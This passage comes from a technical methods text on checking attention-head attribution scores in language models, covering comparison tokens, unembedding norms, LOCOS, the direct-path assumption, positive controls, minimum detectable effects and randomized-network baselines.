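| $z$ for Yuki | 6.1 | 0.4 |

Head A raises "Yuki" far more than any other name. Head B raises names in general, and it raises two wrong names more than the right one.

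Five tokens are enough for an illustration but too few for a study, because even a score above all five has a rank p-value of $1/6$, by the same formula as for random head sets. A few hundred tokens are better, and ranks are safer than $z$ when the scores have heavy tails.

As with random head sets, the spread is not the uncertainty of the average score, which here comes from the variation of $z_h$ between items. A high $z$ does not imply a large effect either. A head that adds 0.02 to the answer's logit, against an average of zero and a spread of 0.003, has a $z$ of 6.7 but practically no influence on the output. Any table of results should therefore include the raw difference $s_h(y) - \mu_h$ next to $z$. The top heads also need to be scored again on new items, because selection inflates their scores.

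No published study seems to apply this full procedure to attention heads, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning. Several studies use parts of it. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sentences with three different names and measured how much credit the last name, C, received for the prediction of C and for the prediction of an unrelated name, B. Their method gave C 23.9 percent of the positive credit when the target was C and 8.7 percent when it was B. AttnLRP gave 54.5 and $-4.3$ percent. A third method, Information Flow Routes, gave 7.2 percent both times, because its scores do not depend on the target. Without the unrelated name, a reader might have taken the 7.2 percent as evidence that C supports its own prediction.

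*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) compares target and control scores for single heads. Its model places digits in a grid with rows, columns and boxes, and some heads lower the logit of a digit that is already present in their part of the grid. Replacing one such head's output with an average gave a suppression score of 1.426 for the target and $-0.170$ for the control. A second head gave 1.690 and $-0.216$. A uniform shift of all logits could not produce opposite signs, so each head's effect depends on the token.

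### Which tokens to compare with

As with random head sets, the choice of comparison decides which rival explanation the check can remove:

| Comparison tokens | Explanation removed | A head that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens of similar frequency | The head raises all tokens, or all common ones | One that raises every name |
| Wrong answers of the same category | The head raises every name | One that raises any name it finds in the text |
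| Distractors present in the text | The head raises any name in the text | One that copies whatever name is in the needle |
| The answer that memory would suggest | The head supports what the model already stored | One that only suppresses the stored answer |

Suppose a head adds 1.3 to "Yuki" and, on average, 0.1 to random tokens, 0.9 to names absent from the text and 1.2 to other names in the text. With a spread of 0.2 in every group, its $z$ is 6 against random tokens, 2 against absent names and 0.5 against the other names in the text. Someone who used only random tokens as a baseline would call it a retrieval head, although it barely distinguishes the right character from the others in the story.

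Distractors from the text are therefore the most demanding of the first three choices, but the usual needle contains only one name. A head that copies any name from the needle, whatever the question, would still favor the correct name over distractors placed elsewhere. A needle such as "Yuki, unlike Omar, lives next to the Semper Opera House" controls for this, because "Omar" is also in the needle but is wrong.

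Comparing with the answer from memory makes sense when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) does this by subtracting a head's logit for the true answer from its logit for the false answer stated in the prompt. This comparison supplements the others because a spread can't be computed from a single stored answer. It can't be used for invented facts, which have no stored answer.

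A head can add 1.3 to the difference between two logits by raising the answer's logit or by lowering the comparison token's. These are different functions, and reporting the head's effect on each logit distinguishes them.

### Token frequency and the length of the unembedding row

Some tokens get large scores from almost any head. One cause is the length of their unembedding rows. If a head writes a vector of length $\lVert a \rVert$ in a random direction of a $d$-dimensional residual stream, its score for token $y$ has a standard deviation of

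$$\frac{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert u_y \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

With $\lVert a \rVert = 20$ and $d = 4096$, the standard deviation is 0.31 for a row of length 1 and 0.63 for a row of length 2. A score of 1.3 is 4.2 standard deviations from zero for the first token but only 2.1 for the second. If the answers have longer rows than the comparison tokens, noise will look like signal.

The length of a token's row is hard to guess from the token's frequency. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which frequent tokens had shorter embeddings than rare ones. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that, early in OLMo-1B's training, the length of output rows increased with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then declined. Matching tokens on frequency alone may therefore leave a difference in length, but the lengths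 are easy to compute from the weights of the model under study.

Token frequency also has a separate effect on these projections. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that a token's average probability is encoded along a direction shared by all unembedding rows. A head that writes along this direction raises every common token at once. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this effect to a few components of the final state that take extreme values for most inputs. Pythia-12B has 36 of them out of 5,120. With all the others set to zero, the model predicted only 195 different tokens over 50,000 texts, compared with 7,504 normally, and it chose "the" 15,272 times. Setting the 36 to zero instead lowered accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 percent.

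In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, however, removing the extreme components lowered performance by less than half a percentage point. Macocco and colleagues also link these components to the last MLP block and to high weights in the final normalization, not to particular heads. Their results are still a practical reason to include $\gamma$ in the projection, since large gains on a few components can change how strongly a head promotes common tokens.

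Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, deal with both biases by adjusting the unembedding rows. To find the tokens most associated with each head of GPT-2 small, they subtract the average row from each row and divide the result by its length. They report that the division gives less weight to tokens that are hard to interpret. This adjustment suits a search for what a head's weights represent, but it suits claims about the model's output less well, because the model does not divide by length and a long row does give a token larger logits. For claims about output, it is better to leave the rows unadjusted and choose comparison tokens with rows of similar length.

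Rotating the answers removes token-level biases more completely. The experimenter writes one version of the text in which Yuki lives next to the opera house and another in which Omar does, then compares the head's score for "Yuki" in the two versions. The unembedding row for "Yuki" is the same in both, so its length and frequency component cannot explain a difference. Rotation also exposes a head that raises "Yuki" in every text. Without rotation, such a head would get a high $z$ on each item where "Yuki" is the answer.

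### The needle against the rest of the text

LOCOS uses a different comparison. It keeps the answer token fixed and compares the positions that the head reads from. Let $\phi_{t,j} = u_{y_t} \cdot o_{t,j}$ be what the head adds to the logit of the correct token $y_t$ at step $t$ by reading from position $j$. If the needle covers $n$ of the $N$ available positions, then

$$\Phi^{+} = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}, \qquad \Phi^{-} = \frac{n}{N - n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j},$$

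and the score is $\Phi^{+} - \Phi^{-}$, averaged over all correct answer tokens. The factor $n/(N-n)$ scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle.

Gema and colleagues illustrate this with invented but, they write, typical numbers. A 12-token needle sits in a text of 3,000 tokens. The head adds 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" from the needle and 58.3 from the other 2,988 positions, so

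$$\Phi^{-} = \frac{12}{2988} \times 58.3 = 0.23,$$

and the score is $4.7 - 0.23 = 4.47$. Per token, the needle contributes about 20 times as much as the rest of the text. But 93 percent of what this head adds to "Yuki" comes from outside the needle, so plain direct logit attribution, which sums over all positions, would mostly measure something other than retrieval from the needle.

In the same illustration, the head's score averages 3.8 over 200 trials, with a 95 percent interval from 3.1 to 4.5, and is positive in 94 percent of them. A second head averages 0.2, with an interval from $-0.1$ to 0.5, and is positive in 53 percent. Gema and colleagues do not count a head like the second as reliably active in retrieval. The intervals describe variation between trials, so they would be just as narrow for a head that raised the wrong names as consistently as the right one.

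The subtraction cancels whatever the head contributes equally from every position. Gema and colleagues give a general preference for frequent tokens as an example, but that cancels only if the head also spreads its attention evenly. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of every common token per unit of attention, wherever it reads, and half its attention goes to the needle. The needle contributes 1.0, and subtracting the scaled remainder of 0.004 leaves a score of almost 1.0, although the head writes nothing specific to the needle. Gema and colleagues prove more generally that LOCOS reduces to a contrast in attention if what a head writes towards the answer does not depend on position.

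The subtraction also doesn't measure a head's effect on other tokens. Two heads could each add 4.7 to "Yuki" from the needle, while the first adds 0.3 to the average wrong name from the needle and the second adds 4.6. LOCOS would score both at 4.47, but only the first helps the model decide who lives next to the opera house. The second may still matter, because it makes the model answer with a name instead of a place. Removing either head could therefore lower the model's benchmark score, so a drop in an ablation wouldn't show which kind of head was removed.

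Combining the two comparisons solves this. Every step in the formula is linear, so it is enough to replace $u_{y_t}$ with

$$u_{y_t} - \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i,$$

where the $u_i$ are the rows of $m$ wrong names. If the wrong names also receive 0.23 from the scaled remainder of the text, the first head scores 4.40 and the second 0.10. Keeping the $m$ scores separate gives the spread as well. This extension of LOCOS is untested, but the code already computes everything it needs except the extra projections.

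### The circularity objection

LOCOS could be criticized for circular selection because it picks heads that write towards the correct answer. To address this, Gema and colleagues removed the heads at the bottom of their ranking, whose negative scores they interpret as large contributions to the answer's logit from outside the needle. If any loss of support for the answer were enough to ruin performance, removing these heads should ruin it too. But in all six models, retrieval stayed about as high as it did after removing random heads.

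This sensible test is weaker than it looks. A negative score means only that $\Phi^{+}$ is smaller than $\Phi^{-}$. A head can score negative by raising the answer's logit when it reads from the rest of the text, or by lowering that logit when it reads from the needle. Removing heads of the second kind should help the model if it does anything, so their harmless removal is not evidence for or against circularity.

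The size of the contributions is also uncertain. Gema and colleagues state that the lowest-ranked heads contribute strongly to the answer's logit, but they show the distribution of the contrast, not of the total contribution. Because of the scaling factor, a head that adds 25 to the answer's logit from outside a 12-token needle and nothing from inside gets a score of only $-0.1$. A head with a score near zero could therefore make a large total contribution or hardly any.

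A more serious problem is that the ablation replaces only a head's query. If a head spreads its attention over the whole text and adds to the answer's logit from nearly everywhere, it will still do so without its normal query, and by about the same amount. The ablation would remove very little of this head's contribution, so the model would keep its performance even if the objection were correct.

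A stronger version would replace the heads' outputs and use control heads that together add as much to the answer's logit as the top heads do, but draw that contribution from tokens outside the needle. If accuracy still fell only for the top heads, the source of the contribution would have to matter. If the model names another character after the ablation, it can no longer pick out the right one. The heads may only have been raising names in general if the model stops answering with names.

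The attention-only variant of LOCOS provides better evidence against circularity. It does not use the answer's unembedding row, yet removing the heads it ranks highest also severely damaged several models. Circularity cannot explain that result, although it could still account for part of LOCOS's lead over the variant.

### The direct-path assumption

Direct logit attribution treats a head's output as if it went straight to the unembedding matrix. *The Hydra Effect* equates the result with the direct effect in causal inference, which is the effect the output would have if no later layer responded to it. But every later layer reads the residual stream and can amplify, cancel or transform what the head wrote.

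If a head writes $(1, 0)$ and the answer's unembedding row is $(0, 1)$, the head's direct contribution to the answer's logit is zero. But if a later layer reads the first component and writes twice its value into the second, the head indirectly raises that logit by 2. If a later layer instead subtracts what an earlier head wrote, the earlier head's direct contribution counts an effect that never reaches the output.

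The projection does not show the main effect of some heads in GPT-2 small. When the task is to complete a sentence with the right name, S-Inhibition heads change the queries of later heads, which copy a name to the output. An S-Inhibition head therefore affects the answer mainly by changing where those later heads attend, rather than by writing along the answer's unembedding row.

The assumption is more accurate near the output, where fewer layers remain. This may be why LOCOS finds mostly late heads in several models. Gema and colleagues checked this explanation with a tuned lens and activation patching.

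If $A_l$ is the matrix of the tuned lens for layer $l$, the corrected score replaces $u_y \cdot o$ with $u_y \cdot A_l\, o$. The lens also has a constant term, which LOCOS can ignore because it does not depend on which position the head reads. In Gemma-3-27B, the corrected scores were still concentrated in layers 35 to 60 of 62, but they also identified two heads in layer 11 that LOCOS had missed. The lens changed the scale of the scores about a hundredfold, so raw scores with and without it are not comparable. Dividing each score by the spread over unsupported tokens would put them on a common scale.

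The lens is linear, so it misses a head whose output becomes useful only after an MLP block has transformed it. Its results also depend on the text used to train it. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted similar lenses on English and on Chinese text. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, while lenses fitted on different samples of the same language did so for at most 10 percent of prompts. A conclusion that rests on a fitted lens should therefore hold for at least two training texts.

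*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) requires no training. It carries each component's output through the later layers while keeping the attention weights and MLP activations at their values from the actual run, so the parts still sum exactly to the final state. This captures later processing that the direct path leaves out. But with fixed attention weights it cannot show one head changing where another attends, so it too would miss that role of the S-Inhibition heads.

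Activation patching, which here copies a head's output into a run without the needle, makes no assumption about the path. In Qwen3-8B, the ten heads with the largest effects were in layers 22 to 35 of 36, mostly in the last three layers. In Gemma-3-12B, the top ten were in layers 35 to 45 of 48. So patching, which accounts for later layers, also finds mostly late heads.

However, patching may also be biased towards late layers. A late head that already carries the answer can restore it in a text without the needle, but an early head that helps later heads find the needle can't, because there is no needle to find. Copying in the other direction, from the run without the needle into the run with it, could reveal the effects of such early heads.

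The two methods agree much less on individual heads. Their top tens share two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. That is more than chance, since two random sets of ten from Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads would share 0.09 on average, but it leaves most of each list unconfirmed. Gema and colleagues conclude that their top heads matter as a group and that the list should not be read as a ranking of individually important heads. Backup heads could explain part of the disagreement, because patching tests one head at a time.

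The choice of comparison token may also explain part of the difference between the LOCOS and patching rankings. Gema and colleagues measured how patching changed the difference between the logits of the right answer and the strongest wrong one. LOCOS doesn't subtract another token's logit, so a head that raises the logits of every name would rank high in LOCOS and low in patching even if the direct-path assumption held exactly. Recomputing LOCOS with the same wrong answer subtracted would separate the two explanations and take almost no extra computation.

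In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS, unlike patching, also ranked several layer-0 heads near the top. Gema and colleagues suggest that later layers may cancel what these heads write, or that other heads may compensate when patching tests these heads one at a time. Chen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, using a method that traces credit from later heads back to earlier ones. They compared sentences in which a name repeats with matched sentences in which none does. A layer-3 head that detects repeated names supplied 4.39 percent of the credit reaching the S-Inhibition heads when a name repeated and 0.21 percent when none did. A layer-0 head supplied a larger share in both cases (13.86 and 14.40 percent), but its contribution had nothing to do with the repetition. The same comparison could test the layer-0 heads in Gemma-3-12B. If they add as much to "Yuki" when the needle names Omar,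 their high scores are not evidence of retrieval.

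## Known positives, untrained models and the smallest detectable effect

Most of the controls so far guard against crediting heads with a function they don't have, but an experiment can also miss a real one. If removing some heads changes nothing, the model may not need them, or the test may be unable to detect the loss. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs a positive control, which runs the same test on a case where the effect is known to exist. If the test fails to detect that effect too, its null results are not evidence about the heads.

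### Where known positives come from

The most convenient positive controls are heads whose function earlier work has established. Induction heads, which continue repeated phrases, are a good choice because they are common and easy to test with repeated text. Xu found that every model tested needed a circuit of three to six heads for this task. In Pythia 1B, the circuit includes an induction head (layer 4, head 4) and a previous-token head (layer 3, head 5). A new score for copying should rank that induction head near the top on repeated text. If it doesn't, a low score for another head is only weak evidence that the head doesn't copy.

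The evidence for a known positive should not come from the score being tested. *ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for estimates of what model components do, ranked 784 heads by their attention to a target value, then removed each of the top 32 on separate prompts. It kept eight of these, with at most two per layer. On 256 further prompts, removing the eight heads did much more damage than removing control heads from the same layers, matched on how selectively they attend and how large a vector they write. The benchmark includes the eight heads because of this last result rather than their attention.

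Induction heads test only whether an instrument can detect copying. A score could find all of them and still miss a head that attends to "Semper Opera House" and raises the logit of "Yuki". Where no suitable head is known, the experimenter can plant an effect. Tracr, for example, turns short programs into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds its test cases on such models. Planted circuits tend to be tidier than learned ones, so an instrument that finds them may still fail on a trained model.

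Simulated data can also test a single step of an analysis. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether a model's loss was unusually flat along certain directions. Near an ordinary minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance, while along a flat direction it grows with a higher power. The fitted exponents were all between 2.000 and 2.002, so they showed no unusual flatness. This null result is credible because the same fitting procedure returned an exponent of 4.00 on a simulated fourth-power curve.

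To test how weak a signal a head score can detect, an experimenter could pick an arbitrary head and add a small multiple of the answer's unembedding row to that head's output whenever the needle is present. The experimenter would then shrink the multiple until the head drops out of the top of the ranking.

A third option is to show that a different intervention affects the same outcome. (The second-outcome check keeps the intervention and measures a different outcome.) *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) studied Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Removing up to 50 heads that seemed to track gene regulation caused no significant loss of performance. Removing random heads lowered performance significantly, which shows that the outcome was sensitive to ablation.

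### A known positive that scored no better than noise

Reblitz-Richardson ran a positive control that failed. The experiment measured how much of a given direction in the residual stream lies inside a subspace built from three "moral" directions, which separate texts by their moral content. The score is the length of the direction's projection onto the subspace divided by the direction's full length, so it runs from 0 to 1. A low score for the direction that signals refusal would suggest that refusal has little to do with the model's representation of morality.

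The positive controls were moral directions left out of the subspace one at a time, and they should have scored high. At the token where OLMo-3 decides whether to refuse, they scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low score for refusal at that token would therefore not have shown that refusal was unrelated to the moral subspace, because directions known to be related to it also scored low.

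The activations at that token vary in very few dimensions. A common measure of this is the participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. It equals $d$ if the variance is spread evenly over $d$ directions, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. At the decision token it was 14.7. A random direction in $d$ dimensions typically has a share of about $\sqrt{3/d}$ inside a three-dimensional subspace. That is 0.03 for 4,096 dimensions but 0.45 for 14.7, so the known positives scored about as high as a typical random direction.

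A low participation ratio is a warning, but the decision to keep or reject a measurement should rest on the positive control. GPT-OSS-20B also has a low participation ratio at the decision token, yet its moral directions scored 0.53, above the threshold of 0.48 for random directions. Relying on the participation ratio alone would have meant rejecting a usable measurement.

### When one dimension dominates the baseline

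Reblitz-Richardson drew the random directions in this experiment from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, so that they would resemble directions the model uses. This is usually a stricter and fairer baseline than uniformly random directions, but it fails when one dimension has far more variance than the rest.

Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one dimension and 1 in each of nine others. A typical random draw has a component of about 10 in the large dimension and a combined length of about 3 in the others. Two such draws are nearly parallel or nearly opposite, with a cosine of about $100/109 = 0.92$ in absolute value. Next to such draws, two real directions with a cosine of 0.8 would look unremarkable, even though a typical random cosine in the nine ordinary dimensions alone is only about 0.33.

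Many current models have a single dimension that holds much of the variance. The largest dimension held 59 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.4 percent in OLMo-3. The 95th percentile of the cosine between random directions was 0.995 in Qwen, 0.90 in Llama and 0.26 in OLMo-3. Almost no real pair of directions could exceed 0.995, so the test would have returned a null result in Qwen even if there were a real effect.

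The usual repair is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation first. This raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. Another repair is to remove every dimension with more than 5 percent of the variance. The two repairs gave opposite answers on one question, with the refusal direction scoring above its controls after rescaling (0.20 against 0.10) but below them after removal (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment of the baseline can settle such a case, and that the measurement has to move to another token or prompt format. Rescaling did not help at OLMo-3's decision token, where the threshold only fell from 0.557 to 0.52, because the problem there was the small number of dimensions, not a single large one.

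Random head sets can fail in the same way. Suppose removing one particular head of a model's 144 ruins performance, and the experimenter draws random sets of 20 heads from the whole model. About 14 percent of the sets will contain that head, so the 95th percentile of the random effects will be close to total failure, and no selected set without that head can exceed it. A plot of the individual draws would show two clusters, and a positive control of moderate strength would fail. The experimenter could then exclude the dominant head from both the selected and the random sets and rerun the comparison on new items.

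### How small an effect the study could have found

Passing a positive control only shows that the instrument can detect effects of that size. A test that finds a strong induction head may still miss a head with a tenth of its effect. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the size of true effect that a study would find significant with a chosen probability, usually 80 percent. Miller obtains it by solving the sample-size formula for the effect:

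$$\delta_{\min} = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a-b)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the standard error of the average paired difference over $n$ items, so at the usual 5 percent significance level the MDE is 2.80 standard errors.

Huang does not report a minimum detectable effect (MDE), but we can compute one from the 95 percent interval for the five selected heads, which is 0.353 to 0.474 nats over 100 held-out items. Half the interval's width is 0.0605, and dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.031. The MDE is therefore $2.80 \times 0.031 = 0.087$ nats. If five other heads had shown no significant effect in this experiment, the experimenter could have reported that an effect above about 0.09 nats was unlikely, but not that there was no effect.

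Random heads from the same layers had an average effect of 0.051 nats. An effect of that size would reach significance in about 38 percent of such experiments, and detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 290 items. This assumes that the effects of weaker heads vary as much from item to item; if they vary less, fewer items would be enough.

A comparison with random heads adds a second limit on the smallest detectable effect. In Huang's comparison of copying with arithmetic, 5 percent of the random sets exceeded 0.163 nats. A selected set with a true difference of exactly 0.163 would pass the test only about half the time, so the nonsignificant result for GPT-2 does not rule out a modest preference for copying. More test items would lower this threshold only to the extent that the spread between random sets comes from noise rather than real differences between heads.

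For right-or-wrong outcomes, the MDE depends on how many answers the ablation changes. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, uses

$$\delta_{\min} = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{disc}}}{n}},$$

where $p_{\text{disc}}$ is the share of items that are right in one condition and wrong in the other. If an ablation changes 20 answers out of 200, the MDE is 6.3 percentage points. If it changes only five, no result can be significant. Even if all five went from right to wrong, an exact two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.0625. When the model samples its answers, averaging over several per question also helps. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the MDE from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

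The MDE is not a cutoff between real and absent effects, since a true effect 70 percent as large would still reach significance half the time. It also can't establish that two effects differ. If removing one head has an effect of 0.09 nats and removing another has an effect of 0.08, with an MDE of 0.087, only the first exceeds the MDE, but the two effects are nearly equal. Using 11 pairs of prompts, Reblitz-Richardson mistakenly concluded that two interventions differed in kind because one effect was above the MDE and the other was below it. That conclusion did not hold with 23 pairs and a direct comparison of the effects.

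### The dead salmon

An untrained model is a control for false positives. It has the same architecture as the trained model but random weights, so it has learned nothing. If an analysis finds a mechanism for sentiment or retrieval in the untrained model, then the analysis can report such a mechanism where none exists.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many places in the fish's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose signal seemed to track the task. The paper reproduces the effect with a BERT language model whose weights are all random. Across 300 film reviews, several components of the model's activations correlated significantly with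 whether the review was positive, at the uncorrected 5 percent level.

Correcting for multiple tests removes that result, but other false findings survive. The paper therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A claim such as "these five heads perform retrieval" is then a simplified model of the network, fitted to a finite number of runs. Researchers should state which questions the simplified model must answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measure error. They should also report the uncertainty and test the claim against a network that lacks the mechanism.

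For this last step, the paper runs the same analysis on many randomly initialized networks and ranks the trained network's result among theirs, computing a rank p-value as in the comparison with random heads. In one demonstration, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. Probes on the trained model did much better than chance at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialized versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model beat the random versions.

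A head study could use this test to account for the fact that some head always ranks first, even in a random model. The experimenter would compare the highest head score in the trained model with the highest in each of 100 random models. Each of these scores is the maximum over the same number of heads, so the comparison corrects for picking the top head.

Even with a perfect baseline, several explanations can fit equally well. The paper gives an example with two components, A and B, that each copy the input, and an output that is 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either component alone leaves the behavior unchanged, so "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" all pass the usual ablation test. Forcing either component to 1 when the input is 0 shows that it affects the output, so only "both do it" remains. Redundant heads create this ambiguity in real models, and comparison with random networks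 does not remove it.

### Randomizing BERT under distributed alignment search

Some methods pass the test with untrained models. Distributed alignment search checks whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. It rotates a layer's activation vector so that one part corresponds to a variable in the algorithm, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. The experimenter then copies that part from one input's run into another's and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The method learns the rotation by optimization, so it might find one that works even in a network with no such variable. The original work on the method found some sign of this in small random networks, where the share of correct predictions rose as high as 0.64 as the hidden layer got wider, compared with 0.5 by chance.

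*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a replication published as a blog post, tested the method on BERT. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another when negation may reverse the answer. The share of correct predictions was 0.872, 0.892 and 0.952 in three runs on the trained model, compared with between 0.360 and 0.393 on a fully random BERT.

The random network may have been an easy test to pass. When the replication randomized the trained model from the top down, the model's F1 score on the task soon fell to 0.333. If that score is an average over the two answers, a model that always gives the same answer would get it on balanced data. Such a network may hardly respond to any intervention, so the method would fail on it whether or not the method tends to overfit.

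Two further checks kept the trained network but changed the algorithm. The score was 0.507 with shuffled labels for the expected answers and 0.503 with randomly assigned variables. These results are more convincing because the network was working normally and could respond, but they rule out only obviously wrong algorithms. A plausible but incorrect algorithm would be a harder test, which the replication leaves for future work.

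### Random networks carry real structure

A positive result on a random network is not always an error, because random weights scramble an input without erasing it. If "happy" and "sad" have different embeddings, their vectors will usually still differ after a random layer, and a probe can use that difference.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied this with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a sum of learned features. They had a language model describe the features, then tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. In many settings, features from random Pythia models scored about as well as features from trained ones. When they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, the score fell almost to chance.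 So the descriptions of features from random models did pick up something real, but probably structure in the text rather than anything the model had learned to compute.

In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models, features at every depth responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that the description score does not capture how abstract a feature is, and they recommend measuring abstractness separately.

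*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the same point about parts of speech, since the token embeddings already contain much of that information. The trained model's lead over the random one therefore measures what training adds. In a test of whether Pythia-160M represents where places are, the trained embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in coordinates. They still explained about 38 percent after passing through random layers, so only the excess over 38 percent is evidence for what the trained layers do.

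The choice of what to randomize therefore determines which claim the comparison can support:

| Control | What it keeps | What a higher score in the trained model supports |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Training produced the signal somewhere |
| Layers random, embeddings trained | The same, plus what the embeddings encode | The layers add to what the embeddings encode |
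| Fresh noise for every token | Trained layers, but no consistent input | The signal depends on which tokens the model sees |
| Early training checkpoint | Architecture and a little training | The signal arises later in training |

The size of the random weights also matters. Heap and colleagues drew some of theirs with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and on several measures the resulting models resembled trained models more closely than a newly initialized model did. Matching the weights in this way probably makes the control harder for heads. Small query and key weights spread attention almost evenly, so most heads in a newly initialized model would score low on any measure of focused attention, even a poor measure.

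Induction scores seem to be low at early checkpoints, before induction heads form, as they should be. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), which trained a small transformer to find and copy matching items, every head had a negligible score at training step 120. By step 200 the loss had dropped, and previous-token heads had formed in the first layer and induction heads in the second. The score a head needs to stand out from chance depends on the context length. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) simulated random attention and found that the threshold at the 1 percent level was 0.72 in a context of four tokens, but only 0.16 in a context of 16.

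Scores computed on raw activation dimensions can also be above chance in an untrained model. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features in the individual dimensions of three models' activations. When the models had random weights, it found none in two of them and 11 in the third. The separation between examples with and without a feature was still better than chance, at 0.60 to 0.68 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.76 to 0.84 after training. The study attributes this above-chance separation to similarities between input embeddings that persist through the random layers.

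Untrained models can test a head score but not an ablation. An untrained model cannot answer needle questions, so its accuracy is already at the floor and removing heads cannot lower it.

### Rejecting every null without confirming the claim

Even a score that rejects every null may not measure what the researcher claims. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) studied this problem in sparse autoencoder features, not attention heads. It trained autoencoders on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and labeled every feature with the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature was active. A label passed if that token was more than four times as common as usual. The study then scored four nulls per layer, and all 16 failed: a random direction, a real feature with its coordinates shuffled, a real feature with noise added, and a feature that was almost never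 active.

The study next took the 150 highest-scoring features from each layer and removed each feature's contribution on new text. If a feature serves the prediction of token $C$, removing it should raise the loss more where $C$ comes next than elsewhere:

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}(\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C})}.$$

A feature counted as supported if $S$ exceeded 1.96 and the loss on $C$ rose. Of the 600 features, 191 had labels too rare in the new text to test, and four had no suitable control. Ablation supported 45 percent of the remaining 405 (95 percent interval: 29 to 58 percent), compared with 0.5 percent of control features that were active about as often and as strongly.

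The label score is therefore informative, but more than half of the testable labels that passed it failed the ablation test. Rejecting all 16 nulls did not reveal this problem because the nulls were too easy. None scored above 1.2, while the real features used to make two of them scored 137 to 187. A null suite is more informative if it includes near misses, such as a feature that responds to a related but different token.

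Failing the ablation test doesn't prove a label wrong, since the test may miss real effects. To check its sensitivity, the study used directions that should affect the labeled token by construction, computed from the gradient of that token's logit. The results differed widely between layers:

| Model and layer | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong sign | Features supported |
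|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.42 |

In the last row, the test detected only 7 percent of the positive controls but supported 42 percent of the features, so it could clearly detect effects there. The positive controls had failed because removing those directions usually hurt other predictions more than the intended one. A failed positive control is a reason to examine both the test and the control. The study relies on the two Pythia-160M layers, where the test detected 90 percent of the positive controls overall and supported 40 percent of the features and none of the matched controls. That sensitivity is too high for missed effects to explain most of the features' failures, but it may be overstated because the study chose these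 layers using the same score that defines detection.

The result also depended on the intervention. Activating a feature where it was normally inactive supported 0.65 of the 405, and 0.70 passed at least one of the two tests. But activation had no matched controls, so some of those passes may reflect a general disturbance. The analysis also changed after a first run, which gave 0.46 for the features and 0.07 for the controls. The gap between features and controls was similar in both versions, so the changes did not create it.

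The 0.45 cannot be used as an estimate for heads, because a feature is a single direction, while a head can write many different vectors and affect many tokens, and ablating the head removes all of these effects at once. The logic of the experiment still applies to heads. If a retrieval score ranks trained heads above random heads and above every head in an untrained model, it has passed its null comparisons, but this doesn't establish that the top heads perform retrieval. Testing that requires an intervention on new texts, matched control heads and a known positive for the intervention. It would also help to report the share of selected heads that pass individually, because an average over the whole set can hide heads that do nothing.
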